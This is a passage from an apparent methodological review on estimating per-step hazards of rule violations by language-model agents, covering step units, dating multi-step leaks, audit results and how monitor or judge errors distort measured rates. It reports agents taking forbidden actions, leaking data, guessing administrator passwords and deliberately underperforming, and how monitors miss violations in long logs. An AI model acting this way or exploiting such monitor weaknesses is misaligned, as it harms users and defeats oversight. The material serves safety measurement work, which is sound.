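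Bouke acknowledges that even a perfect record of attempts would not fully separate the agent's behavior from the effects of its surroundings. An agent may try more often because a block stopped its first plan, or it may learn from blocks which routes are open and so succeed more often. One solution is to hold the blocking fixed. The simulator in *The Missing Boundary* let every available forbidden action take effect, so b was 1 and every attempt at such an action counted. Agents whose context no longer contained the restriction took a forbidden action in 55% of runs when one was available. The rate was zero when none was available, as it would have been for any agent.

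### What evaluators record

Bouke's audit covers 102 evaluations published between January 2025 and September 2026. For each item the paper recommends that evaluators record, the table gives the reason and the state of the published evidence.

| Item | Why it matters | What the audit found |
|---|---|---|
| The unit of a step, the budget, and whether the agent knows the budget | A hazard per tool call can't be compared with one per minute, and an agent may act differently when it knows it is running out of steps | 17 different units; 90 evaluations don't state whether the agent knows its budget |
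| Safe stopping as a separate outcome | An agent that stops can no longer break a rule | 26 treat it as a full outcome; 58 don't record it |
| An exhausted budget, separately from failure | A run that was cut off might have gone on to a violation | 79 merge the two |
| Blocked attempts, separately from successful ones | Together they show whether the agent or the blocking changed | 23 separate them, 12 of these only in part |
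| Step-by-step logs, or at least the number of events at each step | Without them, nobody can calculate a hazard for each step | 26 release logs, six of these only in part |

The full standard has one row of data per step. Each row also records whether the task was possible within the rules, which can matter a great deal. For one kind of unauthorised coordination, Bouke calculates a ratio of 47 between tasks that no model had solved and tasks that at least one model had solved.

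Another field records whether the agent tried to stop and whether the system allowed it to. For example, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 once tried to abort a task, but the command didn't work because of a misconfiguration. It tried to give up seven more times. If the log recorded only outcomes, this agent would appear to have no inclination to stop.

The audit judged that 11 of the 26 evaluations with logs contain enough to estimate the escape hazard, six of them only after someone relabels the data. Nine allow the split into attempts and successes, and three allow an estimate of the hazard of safe stopping. None meets all the conditions. Only five of the 11 count in turns or tool calls, which is necessary to help settle the debate about escalation. The rest use whole runs or other units, such as seconds.

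The evaluation in *Low Reasoning Effort Is Enough for Routine Office Work by Language-Model Agents* (Xu and Wu, 2026) came closest to meeting the standard. Two versions of GPT-5.6 worked through 14 office tasks, such as coding invoices. Each task included an item that the agent could complete only with a forbidden tool. According to Bouke, the released logs distinguish attempted calls from successful ones and exhausted budgets from failures, and lack only a code for safe stopping. But Xu and Wu recorded no use of the forbidden tool in 840 runs, and data without any violations can't show whether violations become more likely over time. They counted a use only if the environment accepted the call, so their result doesn't rule out rejected attempts.

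Reports of real incidents are even less suitable for estimating a hazard. Bouke examined 22, and in 20 of them the agent's action took effect outside its limits. The reports describe the attempt that worked, but not how many earlier attempts failed or in how many similar runs nothing happened.

### How far to trust the audit

Bouke designed both the model and the audit questions, so the questions favour evaluations that record what the model needs. An evaluation could serve its own purpose well and still do badly in the audit. For example, someone who wants to know which of two AI models cheats in more runs may not need a record of safe stops. Bouke acknowledges this bias and tried to limit it by fixing the questions in advance and having a script turn the answers into verdicts.

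One auditor did most of the coding. A second person answered the key questions again for a sample of 30 evaluations, without seeing the auditor's answers. They agreed on the unit of a step in only half of the sample. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.39. It was 0.34 for whether an evaluation's logs had been released. Some of the disagreement arose because many papers define their units badly, using "turn", "tool call" and "run" interchangeably, which supports Bouke's complaint. The disagreement also makes the exact counts less reliable.

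After tightening the definitions, Bouke had 50 evaluations coded again from the original sources, including every one believed at the time to have released logs. Of the 550 new answers, 57 matched neither of the earlier versions. The answers for the other 52 evaluations still come from one person's reading.

Some of the counts may also overstate how little researchers record. If a paper didn't mention blocked attempts or exhausted budgets separately, the audit recorded that it did not distinguish them, even though the underlying logs might. The audit couldn't establish whether step-by-step logs were public for 43 evaluations, so there may be more than 26 public sets. But if partial answers count as a no, only 11 evaluations separate blocked attempts from successful ones. Bouke checked that even if every unclear answer is resolved in the most favourable way, no evaluation with logs meets all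 the conditions. This is the audit's most secure result, but the standard is demanding and the result applies only to published records. AI companies may hold better ones.

### What simpler records can show

The obvious reply to Bouke is that we can find out whether the hazard rises without the full model. We only need the step of the first violation in each run that had one, and the step at which every other run ended. Suppose 600 of 1,000 runs reach step 50 without a violation, and three of them have their first violation at that step. The hazard at step 50 is then 3/600, or 0.5%, whether the other 400 runs ended in success, failure or a violation.

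Koller and colleagues describe the same approach in medicine, where researchers can estimate the hazard of one cause of death by treating patients who die of something else as censored at the time of death. In the waiting game described earlier, Bogdanov and colleagues likewise needed to know only the step at which an agent took the small reward, or that it reached step 20 without taking it.

Bouke's own verdicts support this reply, since the escape hazard can be estimated from 11 evaluations and the full model from none. The audit may even be too strict when it marks down an evaluation for grouping runs that exhausted their budget with runs that failed, on the grounds that the risk set is then unknown. That objection is fair for summary results, but a step-by-step log shows how long a run lasted, however its ending is labelled.

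A hazard estimated this way describes only the runs that are still under way. On its own, it can't predict how many runs will have a violation under a larger budget, because that also depends on how quickly runs finish or stop. It also doesn't show what would have happened in the runs that stopped. Koller and colleagues point out that even complete data can't settle that kind of question, because the answer depends on how one removes the competing event. Preventing lung cancer deaths with a new drug would leave other causes of death alone, whereas getting people to quit smoking would also reduce heart disease. Similarly, agents that can't stop because a button is missing may behave differently from agents ordered to continue, and Bouke's standard would not remove this limit.

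*Knowing When to Stop* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), published after the audit closed, shows how much a few well-chosen fields can add to a record. The study gave eight models software repairs in a deliberately broken environment, with a budget of 80 steps. It recorded unsafe requests, such as guessing an administrator's password, even if the system refused them, so changes in blocking can't hide an attempt. It also marked the step at which the agent had enough information to tell that it was stuck.

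On faults that only outside help could fix, agents reached the dead end after 7.5 steps on average and then made another 38.9 tool calls. About 3.9% of runs, or 166, contained an unsafe request after that point, and none contained one before it. This is hard to explain if every step carried the same risk. In that case, about 15 of the 166 runs would have had their first unsafe request in the first 7.5 steps, even if all of them had lasted the full 80 steps. The result fits the account in which the risk rises when an agent reaches a dead end, but it doesn't show whether the risk keeps rising afterwards.

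Chen and colleagues then gave the agents a tool for handing the problem to a person. The share of runs that ended at a limit, nearly always the step budget, fell from 34.0% to 6.7%, and the average number of calls after the dead end fell from 38.9 to 17.5. The share of runs with an unsafe request fell from 3.89% to 0.68%. If the risk per call had stayed the same, the shorter runs would have lowered that share only to about 1.75%.

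The rest of the fall could have several causes. The tool may have made agents less likely to try something unsafe at each call. Or the risk may be highest in the late calls of long runs, which the tool prevented. The tool also shortened runs most in some of the models that had made the most unsafe requests, which would lower the overall rate by itself. The published averages can't separate these explanations. Chen and colleagues have promised to release all 19,371 runs. Anyone could then count, for each model, how many runs were still under way at each call after the dead end and how many made their first unsafe request at that call.

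## What counts as one step

An analyst could count each tool call in Chen and colleagues' runs as a step. Other researchers count turns, minutes or subtasks, and Bouke's audit found 17 different units. The choice of unit does not affect the run-level violation rate. If an agent has an 18% chance of breaking a rule somewhere in a run of 100 tool calls, that chance stays the same however an analyst divides the run. But the unit determines how the 18% is spread over the steps, so it can make a constant risk appear to rise or hide a real increase.

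### The candidate units

| Unit | What it suits | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Token (a word or part of a word) | Asking how the amount of text in the context affects an agent | No single token breaks a rule, and models split text into tokens differently |
| Tool call | Rules about actions, since agents act through tools | One call can contain one operation or many |
| Model turn | Studying decisions, since the model chooses afresh each turn | One turn can contain any number of calls |
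| Subtask | Comparing tasks built from similar parts | Someone has to decide where each subtask begins, often after seeing the run |
| Minute of human work | Comparing tasks of different lengths | It measures the whole task, so it can't date an action within a run |
| Minute of clock time | Harm that grows with time, such as a customer database left open to the public | A faster agent fits more actions into each minute |
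| Opportunity | Studying what agents do when they could break a rule | Someone has to identify the opportunities, and the agent creates some of them |

Even a familiar unit like the turn has several definitions. *CheckerBench* (2026), which tests agents on writing tools that check code, defines a turn as one message from the model, although the software that ran the agents counts turns differently. *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) counts every message from the user or the model as a turn. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) defines a turn as everything the company's coding agent does between starting work and stopping. The median turn took about 45 seconds, but by January 2026 one in a thousand took more than 45 minutes.

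Tool calls also vary in size. *SearchAuditor* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) counts both the tool calls in failed web searches and the queries and page visits inside those calls. DeepSeek-V4-Pro averaged 58.7 calls and 83.4 queries and visits per run, while Kimi-K2.6 averaged 28.1 calls and 79.5 queries and visits. If both models broke a rule in the same share of such runs, Kimi's hazard per call would be about twice DeepSeek's, but its hazard per query or visit would be about the same.

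An analyst also has to decide whether to count failed steps. *CheckerBench* counts failed calls, whereas *Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs* (2026), a waiting game measured in minutes, leaves out steps with invalid output. If half of an agent's calls late in a run fail, leaving them out doubles the estimated hazard for that part of the run.

The available data sometimes limit the choice of unit. Anthropic classified 998,481 tool calls by its business customers' agents and judged 0.8% of the actions irreversible. It treated each call as a step because it couldn't reliably link customers' requests into sessions. Such a sample doesn't show whether irreversible actions come early or late in a run, and it gives long workflows more weight because they contain more calls.

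If we measure steps in clock time, an agent that makes the same calls in half the time has twice the hazard per minute. Anthropic points out that more capable models may do the same work faster and that subagents can work in parallel. Human time, or how long the task would take a person, doesn't depend on the agent's speed. But if a task would take a person five hours, we can't tell from that total which hour an agent has reached at its 40th call.

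### How batching changes the hazard

Suppose an agent's hazard is 0.2% per tool call throughout a run. Early on it makes two calls per turn, and later it makes eight. If m is the number of calls in a turn and h the hazard per call, the hazard per turn is

H = 1 − (1 − h)^m.

If each call independently has a 0.2% chance of breaking a rule, the chance of at least one violation is about 0.4% in a turn of two calls and 1.6% in a turn of eight. An analyst who counts each turn as one step will see the risk per step rise fourfold, although the risk per call hasn't changed.

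*System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (2026) recommends batching calls in one turn when they don't depend on each other's results, such as reading several files, because the model then rereads its context once instead of once per call. Models differ in how much they batch. In *E-Bench* (2026), Seed-2.1-Pro averaged 1.8 calls per turn, while some other models averaged at least four. Some systems also let the model write a program that calls the tools. *ProgAgent* (2026) describes such programs, which can contain loops, so a single turn may make a very large number of calls.

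These figures don't show that agents batch more as a run goes on. But an agent could easily do so, for example by inspecting files one at a time and then editing them all together.

An analyst who knows the batch sizes can correct for them. Dividing −ln(1 − H) by m gives 0.2% for both kinds of turn in the example. This assumes that each call carries its own risk, which may be wrong. If an agent decides once per turn whether to respect a rule, a turn of eight calls may be no riskier than a turn of two. If the hazard were 0.4% for both turns, the correction would make the hazard per call appear to fall from 0.2% in the two-call turn to 0.05% in the eight-call turn.

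Researchers could test which assumption is closer to the truth by giving agents the same tasks with small and large batches of calls. *W&D* (2026) describes prompts that tell an agent how many calls to make in each turn. If the total number of calls stays the same, larger batches should lower the run-level violation rate if the risk comes with each turn, because the run has fewer turns. The rate shouldn't change if the risk comes with each call. The comparison wouldn't be perfect, since an agent that sends eight calls at once can't react to the first result before sending the others.

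Counting every tool call as a step can also hide a real rise in risk, because different kinds of step carry different risks. Suppose every early call is a substantive action with a 0.2% risk of a violation. Later, while waiting for a long computation, the agent makes three harmless status checks for every substantive action, and the risk of each substantive action has doubled to 0.4%. The average risk per call is now 0.1%, so a chart by tool call would show the risk halving. Leaving out the status checks would reveal the rise, but the analyst should decide which calls to leave out before seeing which ones contain violations.

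### Violations that no single step contains

Violations like the one in the office run are hard to measure with any unit. The agent read customers' emails, saved the material and sent it outside the company, and each action was acceptable by itself. Dhodapkar and Pishori handle this by tracking the most sensitive data the agent has read so far, the most powerful kind of tool it has used, and whether its actions can be undone. A run becomes a violation once it combines sensitive data, network access and an irreversible action. In the office run, this happened when the agent sent the email.

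This method treats a leak as occurring at the last action in the sequence, but it can be wrong because it doesn't record the order of events. Suppose an agent emails a harmless agenda outside the company, then reads customer records, and then permanently overwrites a local file. Under a literal reading of the rules, this run would count as a violation even though no customer data left the company.

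An analyst could also date the leak to the first action, when the agent read the emails, or to a decisive action in between, such as saving raw customer data in the file from which the agent would write its summary. The choice changes the steps at which the hazard appears. Suppose an agent has a 0.2% chance at each step of starting a sequence that ends in a leak exactly 20 steps later, and every run lasts 100 steps. Out of 1,000 runs, about 148 will contain a leak.

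| Date of the violation | Steps with zero hazard | Steps with a 0.2% hazard |
|---|---|---|
| First action | 81–100 | 1–80 |
| Decisive action, halfway through the sequence | 1–10 and 91–100 | 11–90 |
| Last action | 1–20 | 21–100 |

The risk appears to fall during the run if we date the 148 leaks to their first action, and to rise if we date them to their last. The first method counts no leaks after step 80, because a sequence that starts later can't finish before the run ends, and the second counts none in the early steps, because a leak takes 20 steps to complete.

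Small shifts in the date of a violation matter in short runs. Dhodapkar and Pishori's runs averaged 8.3 steps, and their monitor raised the alarm an average of 3.7 steps before a violation. Dating violations to the alarm would make them earlier by almost half the length of a run. If violations are dated to the last action instead, the paper's published transition probabilities imply that an agent starting in the safe state has no chance of a violation at step 1, about a 5% chance at step 2 and about a 9% chance at step 5. The chance of completing a leak does rise, but that doesn't show that the agent has become more willing to leak data.

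*Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows how far apart the dates can be, using the 1,794 coding runs mentioned earlier. In the failed runs, the agent made its decisive error at a median of step 7, the run became unrecoverable at about step 12, and the first visible sign appeared at about step 16. The median failed run had 27 steps. In one run, a command to enter a folder failed silently at step 2, and the agent built an entire website in the wrong place before an error message appeared at step 23. These were failed tasks, not violations, but a leak can also go unnoticed for many steps.

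The step containing the decisive action is often the most interesting, since it is closest to the agent's choice, but it is also the hardest to identify. Liang and colleagues defined the decisive action as the earliest decision that, if corrected, would have made a right answer possible again. Their annotators could also mark a range of messages as acceptable locations for that decision, which averaged 4.3 messages, and they discarded runs in which no single decision stood out. In *AgentAtlas* (2026), models asked to find the decisive step were often off by one. Some may have pointed to the result that revealed the error instead of the decision that caused it.

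When estimating a hazard, it is usually safest to count a violation at the action that completes it. An analyst can identify that action without knowing what the agent does next, whereas reading customers' emails is the start of a leak only if the agent later sends them. Earlier actions are still worth recording as separate events because they show how the agent got into a position to break the rule.

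### One breach or many

Some violations continue over many steps. An agent might log in with a password it was forbidden to use and make 50 calls before logging out. The extra calls change neither the run-level rate nor the hazard, which concerns only the first violation. *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (2026) labels a run unsafe if the agent took at least one violating action, so one counts the same as 50. Under Shen and colleagues' definition, a run stays unsafe even if the agent later repairs the damage.

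The repeat-violation rate depends on how we count. In the baseline example, 181 of 1,000 runs have a violation, and about 9,300 steps remain after their first violations. Suppose each breach lasts five steps, and an agent is no more likely to start a second breach than it was to start the first. If we count every step of a breach as a violation, those runs contain nearly 800 further violations, a repeat rate of about 8.5%. The chance of starting another breach is still 0.2% per step, so violations seem to cluster only because we count each breach five times.

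Counting this way also makes violations appear to escalate. Across all 1,000 runs, the share in violation would rise from 0.2% at step 1 to 1.0% at step 5, only because earlier breaches are still going on. In Dhodapkar and Pishori's model, a run that reaches a violation stays in that state with 100% probability, because a violation such as sending an email can't be undone. Reading that 100% as a repeat-violation rate would wrongly suggest that an agent that breaks a rule once does so again at every later step.

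A better rule is to count a new violation only when the agent makes a new decision to break the rule, for example by logging in again or using a different forbidden password. The risk set should also exclude steps taken during a breach, because an agent can't start a breach that is already under way. Deciding what to count still requires judgement. If one agent deletes 50 protected files with a single command and another uses 50 commands, each has 50 violations when we count files, but the first has only one when we count commands. Counting files better measures the harm, while counting commands better measures how often the agent chose to act.

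### Opportunities as the unit

Shen and colleagues count only what they call safety-critical opportunities, which excludes many harmless steps. They define the hazard as the chance of a first violation at the next opportunity, given the run so far. The risk of a whole run therefore depends on how many opportunities it contains rather than how many dialogue turns.

A constant hazard makes a violation certain over unlimited time. Shen and colleagues prove that a changing hazard also does if its lower bounds at each opportunity add up to infinity, but a hazard that falls fast enough may not. For example, if the hazard starts at 50% and halves at each opportunity, about 29% of agents will never break the rule.

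Their experiments show why the unit matters. In one task, a user asks the agent to delete a file but back it up first. The user and agent then chat for 84 messages about Kyoto, architecture and other harmless subjects. Finally, the user asks the agent to resume the task but doesn't repeat the backup instruction. The agent has no reason to touch the file during the chat, so the conversation contains many turns but only one real opportunity to break the rule.

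When the history was long and the user didn't repeat the rule, GPT-5.5 completed the task unsafely in 12.4% of runs, compared with 1.0% when the history was short. Each task had one sensitive action, so these are roughly the risks per opportunity, and they differ by a factor of 12. If the short version had two exchanges between user and agent and the long version had 44, the risk per exchange would be about 0.5% in the short version and 0.3% in the long one. The risk per exchange would fall even though the risk per opportunity rises, because most of the added exchanges gave the agent no opportunity to break the rule.

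The paper's headline figure of 11.5% is the share of matched pairs in which GPT-5.5 completed the task safely when the user repeated the rule and unsafely when the user didn't. This helps to isolate the effect of having to recall the rule, but it doesn't measure the hazard per opportunity.

Counting by opportunity can mislead because an agent partly chooses its own opportunities. One agent may summarise customer feedback from an anonymous survey, while another opens the full customer database, which gives it the chance to leak the data. Suppose an agent breaks the rule at 5% of its opportunities throughout a run, but opportunities make up 2% of its calls early on and 8% later. Its hazard per call rises from 0.1% to 0.4%, while its hazard per opportunity stays at 5%. Counting by opportunity hides a real escalation if the extra opportunities arose because the agent started looking for passwords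 it didn't need. But the agent's behaviour may not have changed if they arose because the second half of the task required the database.

The backup test largely avoids this problem because the task dictates the sensitive action. In open-ended work, it helps to report both how often opportunities to break the rule arise per call and how often the agent takes them. Multiplying the two gives the hazard per call, and reporting them separately shows which one has changed.

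### What a fixed unit can settle

Bouke requires researchers to fix the unit in advance and apply it the same way in every condition. This prevents them from trying calls, turns and minutes and then publishing whichever shows the steepest rise. Researchers should also set consistent rules in advance for dating a violation that takes several steps and for deciding when a continuing breach ends.

Even with a fixed unit, some steps can contain more activity than others. If researchers choose the turn in advance and the agent goes from two calls per turn to eight, the fourfold rise in the example still appears. A fixed unit also doesn't make separate studies comparable, because converting a hazard per call into a hazard per minute requires knowing the number of calls per minute at each stage of the run.

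Researchers can reduce both problems by logging every call with its turn number, its time and whether it offered an opportunity to break a rule. If the hazard rises per turn but not per call, the most likely explanation is a change in batching. If it rises per call but not per opportunity, researchers can next check whether the task or the agent created the extra opportunities.

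## Deciding what is a violation and detecting it

Once an analyst has fixed the unit, someone has to decide which steps contain a violation. Two careful readers can agree on everything an agent did and still disagree about whether the rule forbade it. A reader can also miss a violation or flag a harmless step by mistake. A better judge makes fewer of these mistakes, but it can't settle a disagreement about what the rule forbids.

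### Unclear rules

Rules about scope often cause disagreement, because the same action can be fine on one system and forbidden on another. *ScopeBench* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026) gave agents mock security reviews of websites. In one task, a client suspected that an ordinary user could read a restricted support ticket, and wanted the agent to check without changing any ticket's owner. The agent was allowed to request the ticket, but it broke the rule if it first reassigned the ticket to itself. An instruction to "avoid" something can sound like advice, so the graders also had a list of forbidden actions and exceptions for each task.

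Graders also need to know whether failed attempts count. Caldwell and colleagues counted a forbidden request even if the website rejected it, but not an agent's thoughts about making one. If only successful requests counted, a change in blocking could look like a change in the agent's behaviour, as Bouke's model shows.

Definitions also differ on whether a violation must be intentional. *OS-Sentinel* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studied agents that operate phones and counted an accidental leak of private data as a violation, even if the user's request was harmless. That makes sense for measuring harm, but to find out whether an agent becomes more willing to break rules, an analyst would have to label accidental and deliberate violations separately.

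Some researchers count only serious cases. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* classed a session as severe if the misbehaviour was flagrant or consequential. "Flagrant" meant blatant and persistent, or with evidence of malicious intent. "Consequential" covered destructive actions that are hard to reverse and unreviewed code pushed straight to production. These criteria suit whole sessions, but applying them to single steps could make an agent appear to escalate when it hadn't. An agent can't be persistent on its first attempt, and code usually reaches production near the end of a job, so more of the agent's later actions would count as severe even if it ignored its restrictions at a constant rate.

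Borderline cases can have the same effect. Suppose clear violations make up 0.1% of steps throughout a run, while borderline ones rise from 0.05% of early steps to 0.2% of late steps. A labeller who counts only clear violations will find a constant rate of 0.1%, while one who also counts borderline cases will find that the rate doubles from 0.15% to 0.3%. Both have read the log correctly, so it would be best to publish both rates.

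### How far people agree

Sun and colleagues had two people independently label a fifth of their phone runs. Their agreement on whether a run was unsafe had a kappa of 0.78, where 1 would be perfect. Their choices of the first unsafe step differed by only 0.41 steps on average. Most runs were short, at five to 12 steps, and the sample favoured easy cases. An initial screening had kept only about 18% of the runs, partly because it removed those in which nobody could clearly define the unsafe behaviour. Anyone estimating a hazard has to label the unclear runs as well.

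Labellers have more chances to disagree when logs are longer. For *ScopeJudge* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026), a companion to *ScopeBench*, professional security testers individually labelled 4,897 tool calls from 100 runs. All five labellers agreed on 88.1% of the calls but on only 68 of the 100 runs, because a single disputed call can decide whether a run contains a violation. Most of the calls they agreed on were harmless. They disagreed on about 580 calls, more than the roughly 380 labelled as violations in the final data.

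High agreement can hide the same problem when violations are rare. In *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026), a study of an agent that takes food and drink orders, two people separately checked 80 conversations for defects. They agreed on 72, or 90%, but one flagged 15 conversations and the other nine, with only eight in common. The kappa was 0.61. Seven of the eight disagreements were real defects that one person had overlooked, so clearer rules would have prevented few of them.

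People also find it easier to agree that a run went wrong than on how. In *ATBench*, Li, Luo and colleagues (2026) asked three people to classify 50 unsafe runs. Their answers matched the benchmark's final labels 84.7% of the time for the source of the risk and 84.7% for the harm it caused, but only 67.3% for the kind of unsafe behaviour (the "failure mode"). A full audit of the benchmark's 1,000 runs changed five verdicts of safe or unsafe, but 165 of the finer labels. The verdicts may have been unusually clear, since a program had generated the runs to be safe or unsafe. Even so, a hazard for all violations together is probably more reliable than separate hazards for, say, unconfirmed actions and faulty planning.

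### How well models find the step

*HINTBench* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could find the risky steps in agent runs that averaged 24 steps. Nobody attacked the agent in these runs. It made mistakes on its own, such as submitting a payment without checking the recipient. A model's answer counted as correct if it fell within three steps of the actual risky step, which is generous because that range covers seven steps, more than a quarter of an average run.

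People scored about 90 out of 100 on F1, which combines the share of risky steps found with the share of flags that were right. The best models scored about 60. They did better at judging whether a run was unsafe, scoring about 80 compared with 91 for people. The models tested included Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5, which newer models have since replaced, but the gap shows that a judge can be adequate for measuring the share of unsafe runs and still be poor at identifying the step where a violation occurred. An error of three steps hardly matters for a slow trend over 100 steps, but it can blur a sudden jump, such as the one that some of the evidence on dead ends suggests.

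Wang and colleagues also cut the unsafe logs immediately after the first risky action. The best score for telling safe from unsafe fell from about 80 to 64, and most judges labeled too many of the shortened runs safe. The cut removed some later risky steps, so the judges had less to find. But the judges may also have relied on the aftermath of a mistake, such as an error message or a false report to the user. Judges may therefore miss more violations in the last few steps of a run, where there is little aftermath, which would make the hazard appear to fall just before runs end.

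### Correcting for a judge's errors

Two numbers describe how often a judge is wrong. Its sensitivity, Se, is the share of real violations that it flags. Its specificity, Sp, is the share of harmless steps that it leaves unflagged, so its false-alarm rate is 1 − Sp. If h is the true rate of violations, the judge flags a share

q = Se × h + (1 − Sp) × (1 − h)

of all steps, where the first term is the violations it catches and the other is its false alarms. Collecting the terms in h gives q = (Se + Sp − 1) × h + (1 − Sp), and solving for h gives

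h = (q + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1).

This is the Rogan–Gladen correction, published in 1978 for medical screening tests. The denominator is Youden's J, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that flags harmless steps at the same rate as violations. When J is small, the formula magnifies any error in the inputs. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) recommends reporting J with every corrected estimate.

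When violations are rare, a judge's false alarms distort the measured rate more than its misses do. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) works through a case from Pinterest, where a language model labels samples of what users see. The same arithmetic applies to agents. If 0.1% of a million steps are violations, there are 1,000 violations and 999,000 harmless steps. A judge that catches every violation but also flags 0.1% of harmless steps will flag 1,000 violations and 999 harmless steps, so about half of its flags are wrong and the measured rate is about twice the true one. If the judge also misses a tenth of the violations, the measured rate drops only from 0.2% to 0.19%.

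Dobi and colleagues therefore tune their labelling prompts to avoid false alarms, as long as the model still catches enough violations. They apply the correction once the false-alarm rate reaches about a tenth of the measured rate. If the measured rate is 0.2%, that threshold is 0.02%, or one false alarm in 5,000 harmless steps.

False alarms also accumulate over a run. If a detector wrongly flags 0.1% of safe steps, 9.5% of 100-step runs without a violation would get at least one flag. Some of the results in *OS-Sentinel* may reflect this. When systems had to check each step and find the first unsafe one, the best scored 31.4 out of 100. Half of the runs were safe, so under the scoring formula a system that never raised an alarm would have scored 50.

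### What the correction does in practice

*ScopeBench* applied the correction to whole runs. No task could be completed without breaking the rule. Each had a secret code that an agent could reach only by breaking the rule, so submitting the code proved a violation. Agents submitted the code in 227 of 1,440 runs. Claude Sonnet 5, acting as a judge, read the other 1,213 runs and flagged 331 as violations. An expert then labelled 50 flagged and 50 unflagged runs without seeing the judge's verdicts. The expert agreed with 36 of the 50 flags and found no violations in the 50 unflagged runs.

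From these results, Caldwell and colleagues estimated a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 90.5%. The correction reduces the 331 flagged runs to about 238 real violations and lowers the overall violation rate from 38.8% to 32.3%.

The estimated number of hidden violations depends heavily on the judge's specificity. In an earlier check on the 100 runs from *ScopeJudge*, the same judge had a specificity of 65.4%. Eight of its nine false alarms there were on runs that one or two of the five experts had also flagged, so much of the apparent error was disagreement about the rule. Using 65.4% in the formula for the 1,213 runs gives a negative number of hidden violations. That can't be right, because in 46 of those runs the secret code appears in the results of the agent's tool calls, which proves that the agent had broken the rule.

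The sensitivity is also uncertain. If 6% of the 882 unflagged runs (about 53) had contained a violation, an expert checking 50 of the 882 would still have had about a 5% chance of finding no violations.

An average specificity may also be wrong for a particular agent. The judge flagged 16 (9.3%) of the 172 runs in which the model Trinity Large Thinking hadn't submitted the code. A false-alarm rate of 9.5% would produce about 16 flags even if there were no violations, so the correction removes all 16. They may all have been false alarms, or the judge may have made fewer mistakes on this model's logs than on the others.

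In the ordering agent that Zhang and colleagues studied, missed faults were the bigger problem. Human reviewers found nine recurring faults in one batch of test conversations, and the agent's automated quality check had caught two of them. In a batch of 100 conversations, the check passed every conversation, while reviewers confirmed 23 defects. Across all batches, it caught about 18% of the recurring faults. Only some of these quality problems, such as mishandling a customer's confirmation of an order, broke a rule.

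The language model behind the check had detected many of the defects. It wrote notes about suspected bugs in 125 of 220 conversations, and 114 of those notes concerned order confirmation or the shopping cart. But the scoring form had no category for such problems, so 113 of the 114 were filed under "brand voice", and the final pass-or-fail check ignored the scores. Sensitivity therefore depends on the scoring form and surrounding software as well as on the model.

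If such a check has a sensitivity of 20% and no false alarms, and it flags 10% of conversations, the corrected rate is 50%. If it flags nothing, as in the batch with 23 defects, the formula gives zero or less however many defects there are. Finding the true rate then requires separate evidence, such as human review.

### When errors create or hide escalation

Whether a judge's errors change during the run matters most for measuring the shape of the hazard. The table gives four examples, each with the true and measured hazard early and late in a run.

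| Judge's errors | True hazard, early to late | Measured hazard, early to late |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% false alarms throughout, no misses | 0.02% to 0.08% | 0.12% to 0.18% |
| Half of violations missed throughout, no false alarms | 0.02% to 0.08% | 0.01% to 0.04% |
| False alarms rise from 0.1% to 0.3%, no misses | 0.05% throughout | 0.15% to 0.35% |
| Misses rise from 5% to 60%, no false alarms | 0.10% to 0.20% | 0.095% to 0.08% |

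A constant false-alarm rate makes a real rise look smaller. In the top row, the hazard quadruples but the measured rate rises only 1.5-fold, because the judge's false alarms add 0.1 percentage points to both the earlier and later rates. Subtracting the false alarms recovers the fourfold rise, but only if the analyst knows the false-alarm rate precisely. If the analyst estimates it at 0.09%, the corrected rise is threefold, and at 0.11% it is sevenfold.

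If the judge misses the same share of violations at every step, the ratio in the table doesn't change, but the measured hazard can appear to rise when violations tend to recur. A run whose first violation is missed stays in the risk set, and a later violation may be recorded as its first. Suppose the true hazard is a constant 0.2% per step, the rate of repeat violations is 2% per step, and the judge misses half of all violations. The measured hazard starts at 0.10% but reaches about 0.16% by step 100, because about 6% of the runs still in the risk set have already had a violation.

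A judge that reads the whole log may also flag steps more readily after its first flag. Suppose an agent never breaks a rule, and the judge's false-alarm rate per step is 0.1% until its first flag in a run and 1% afterwards. By step 100, about 9% of runs have an earlier flag, and the judge flags nearly 0.19% of runs at that step, up from 0.1% at step 1. The apparent repeat-violation rate is ten times the apparent hazard of a first violation.

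Judges can score long logs as too suspicious even without an earlier flag. In *Paranoid Monitors*, Yang, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) artificially lengthened the logs of agents making bank transfers. Beyond 30,000 tokens, standard monitors gave harmless runs higher suspicion scores than malicious ones.

Other judges miss more violations as logs get longer, which hides escalation. In *Classifier Context Rot*, Martin and Roger tested whether Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 could detect subtly dangerous actions by coding agents. The models missed these actions two to 30 times as often when 800,000 tokens of harmless activity came first. In the last row of the table, misses become 12 times as common, so a hazard that doubles appears to fall. Reminding the models of their task at intervals through the log only partly reduced the problem.

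The kind of violation can also change during a run. According to Zhang and colleagues, the ordering agent's check did worst on faults that involve several turns. For instance, one customer filled a cart, then mentioned a dairy allergy and asked to confirm the order anyway. A judge has to compare the allergy with the cart's contents to see the danger. Such faults require some history, so a judge that overlooks them will miss more violations late in a run than early on.

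Judges differ so much that their average accuracy can be misleading. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) tested seven monitors on sessions of two to 64 turns. In one version of the test, average accuracy declined smoothly as sessions got longer, but no single monitor followed that pattern. Two that were nearly perfect on short sessions did barely better than chance on long ones, and nothing in their results on short sessions predicted the drop.

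Comparing short logs with long ones isn't enough to measure how log length affects detection, because the logs may contain different behaviour. *Using chunked monitoring to detect deception* separated log length from how a model deliberately underperformed. When the model did so by refusing, the monitors caught more cases in longer logs. A fair test would place the same action at several positions in otherwise similar logs.

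### Reducing the bias

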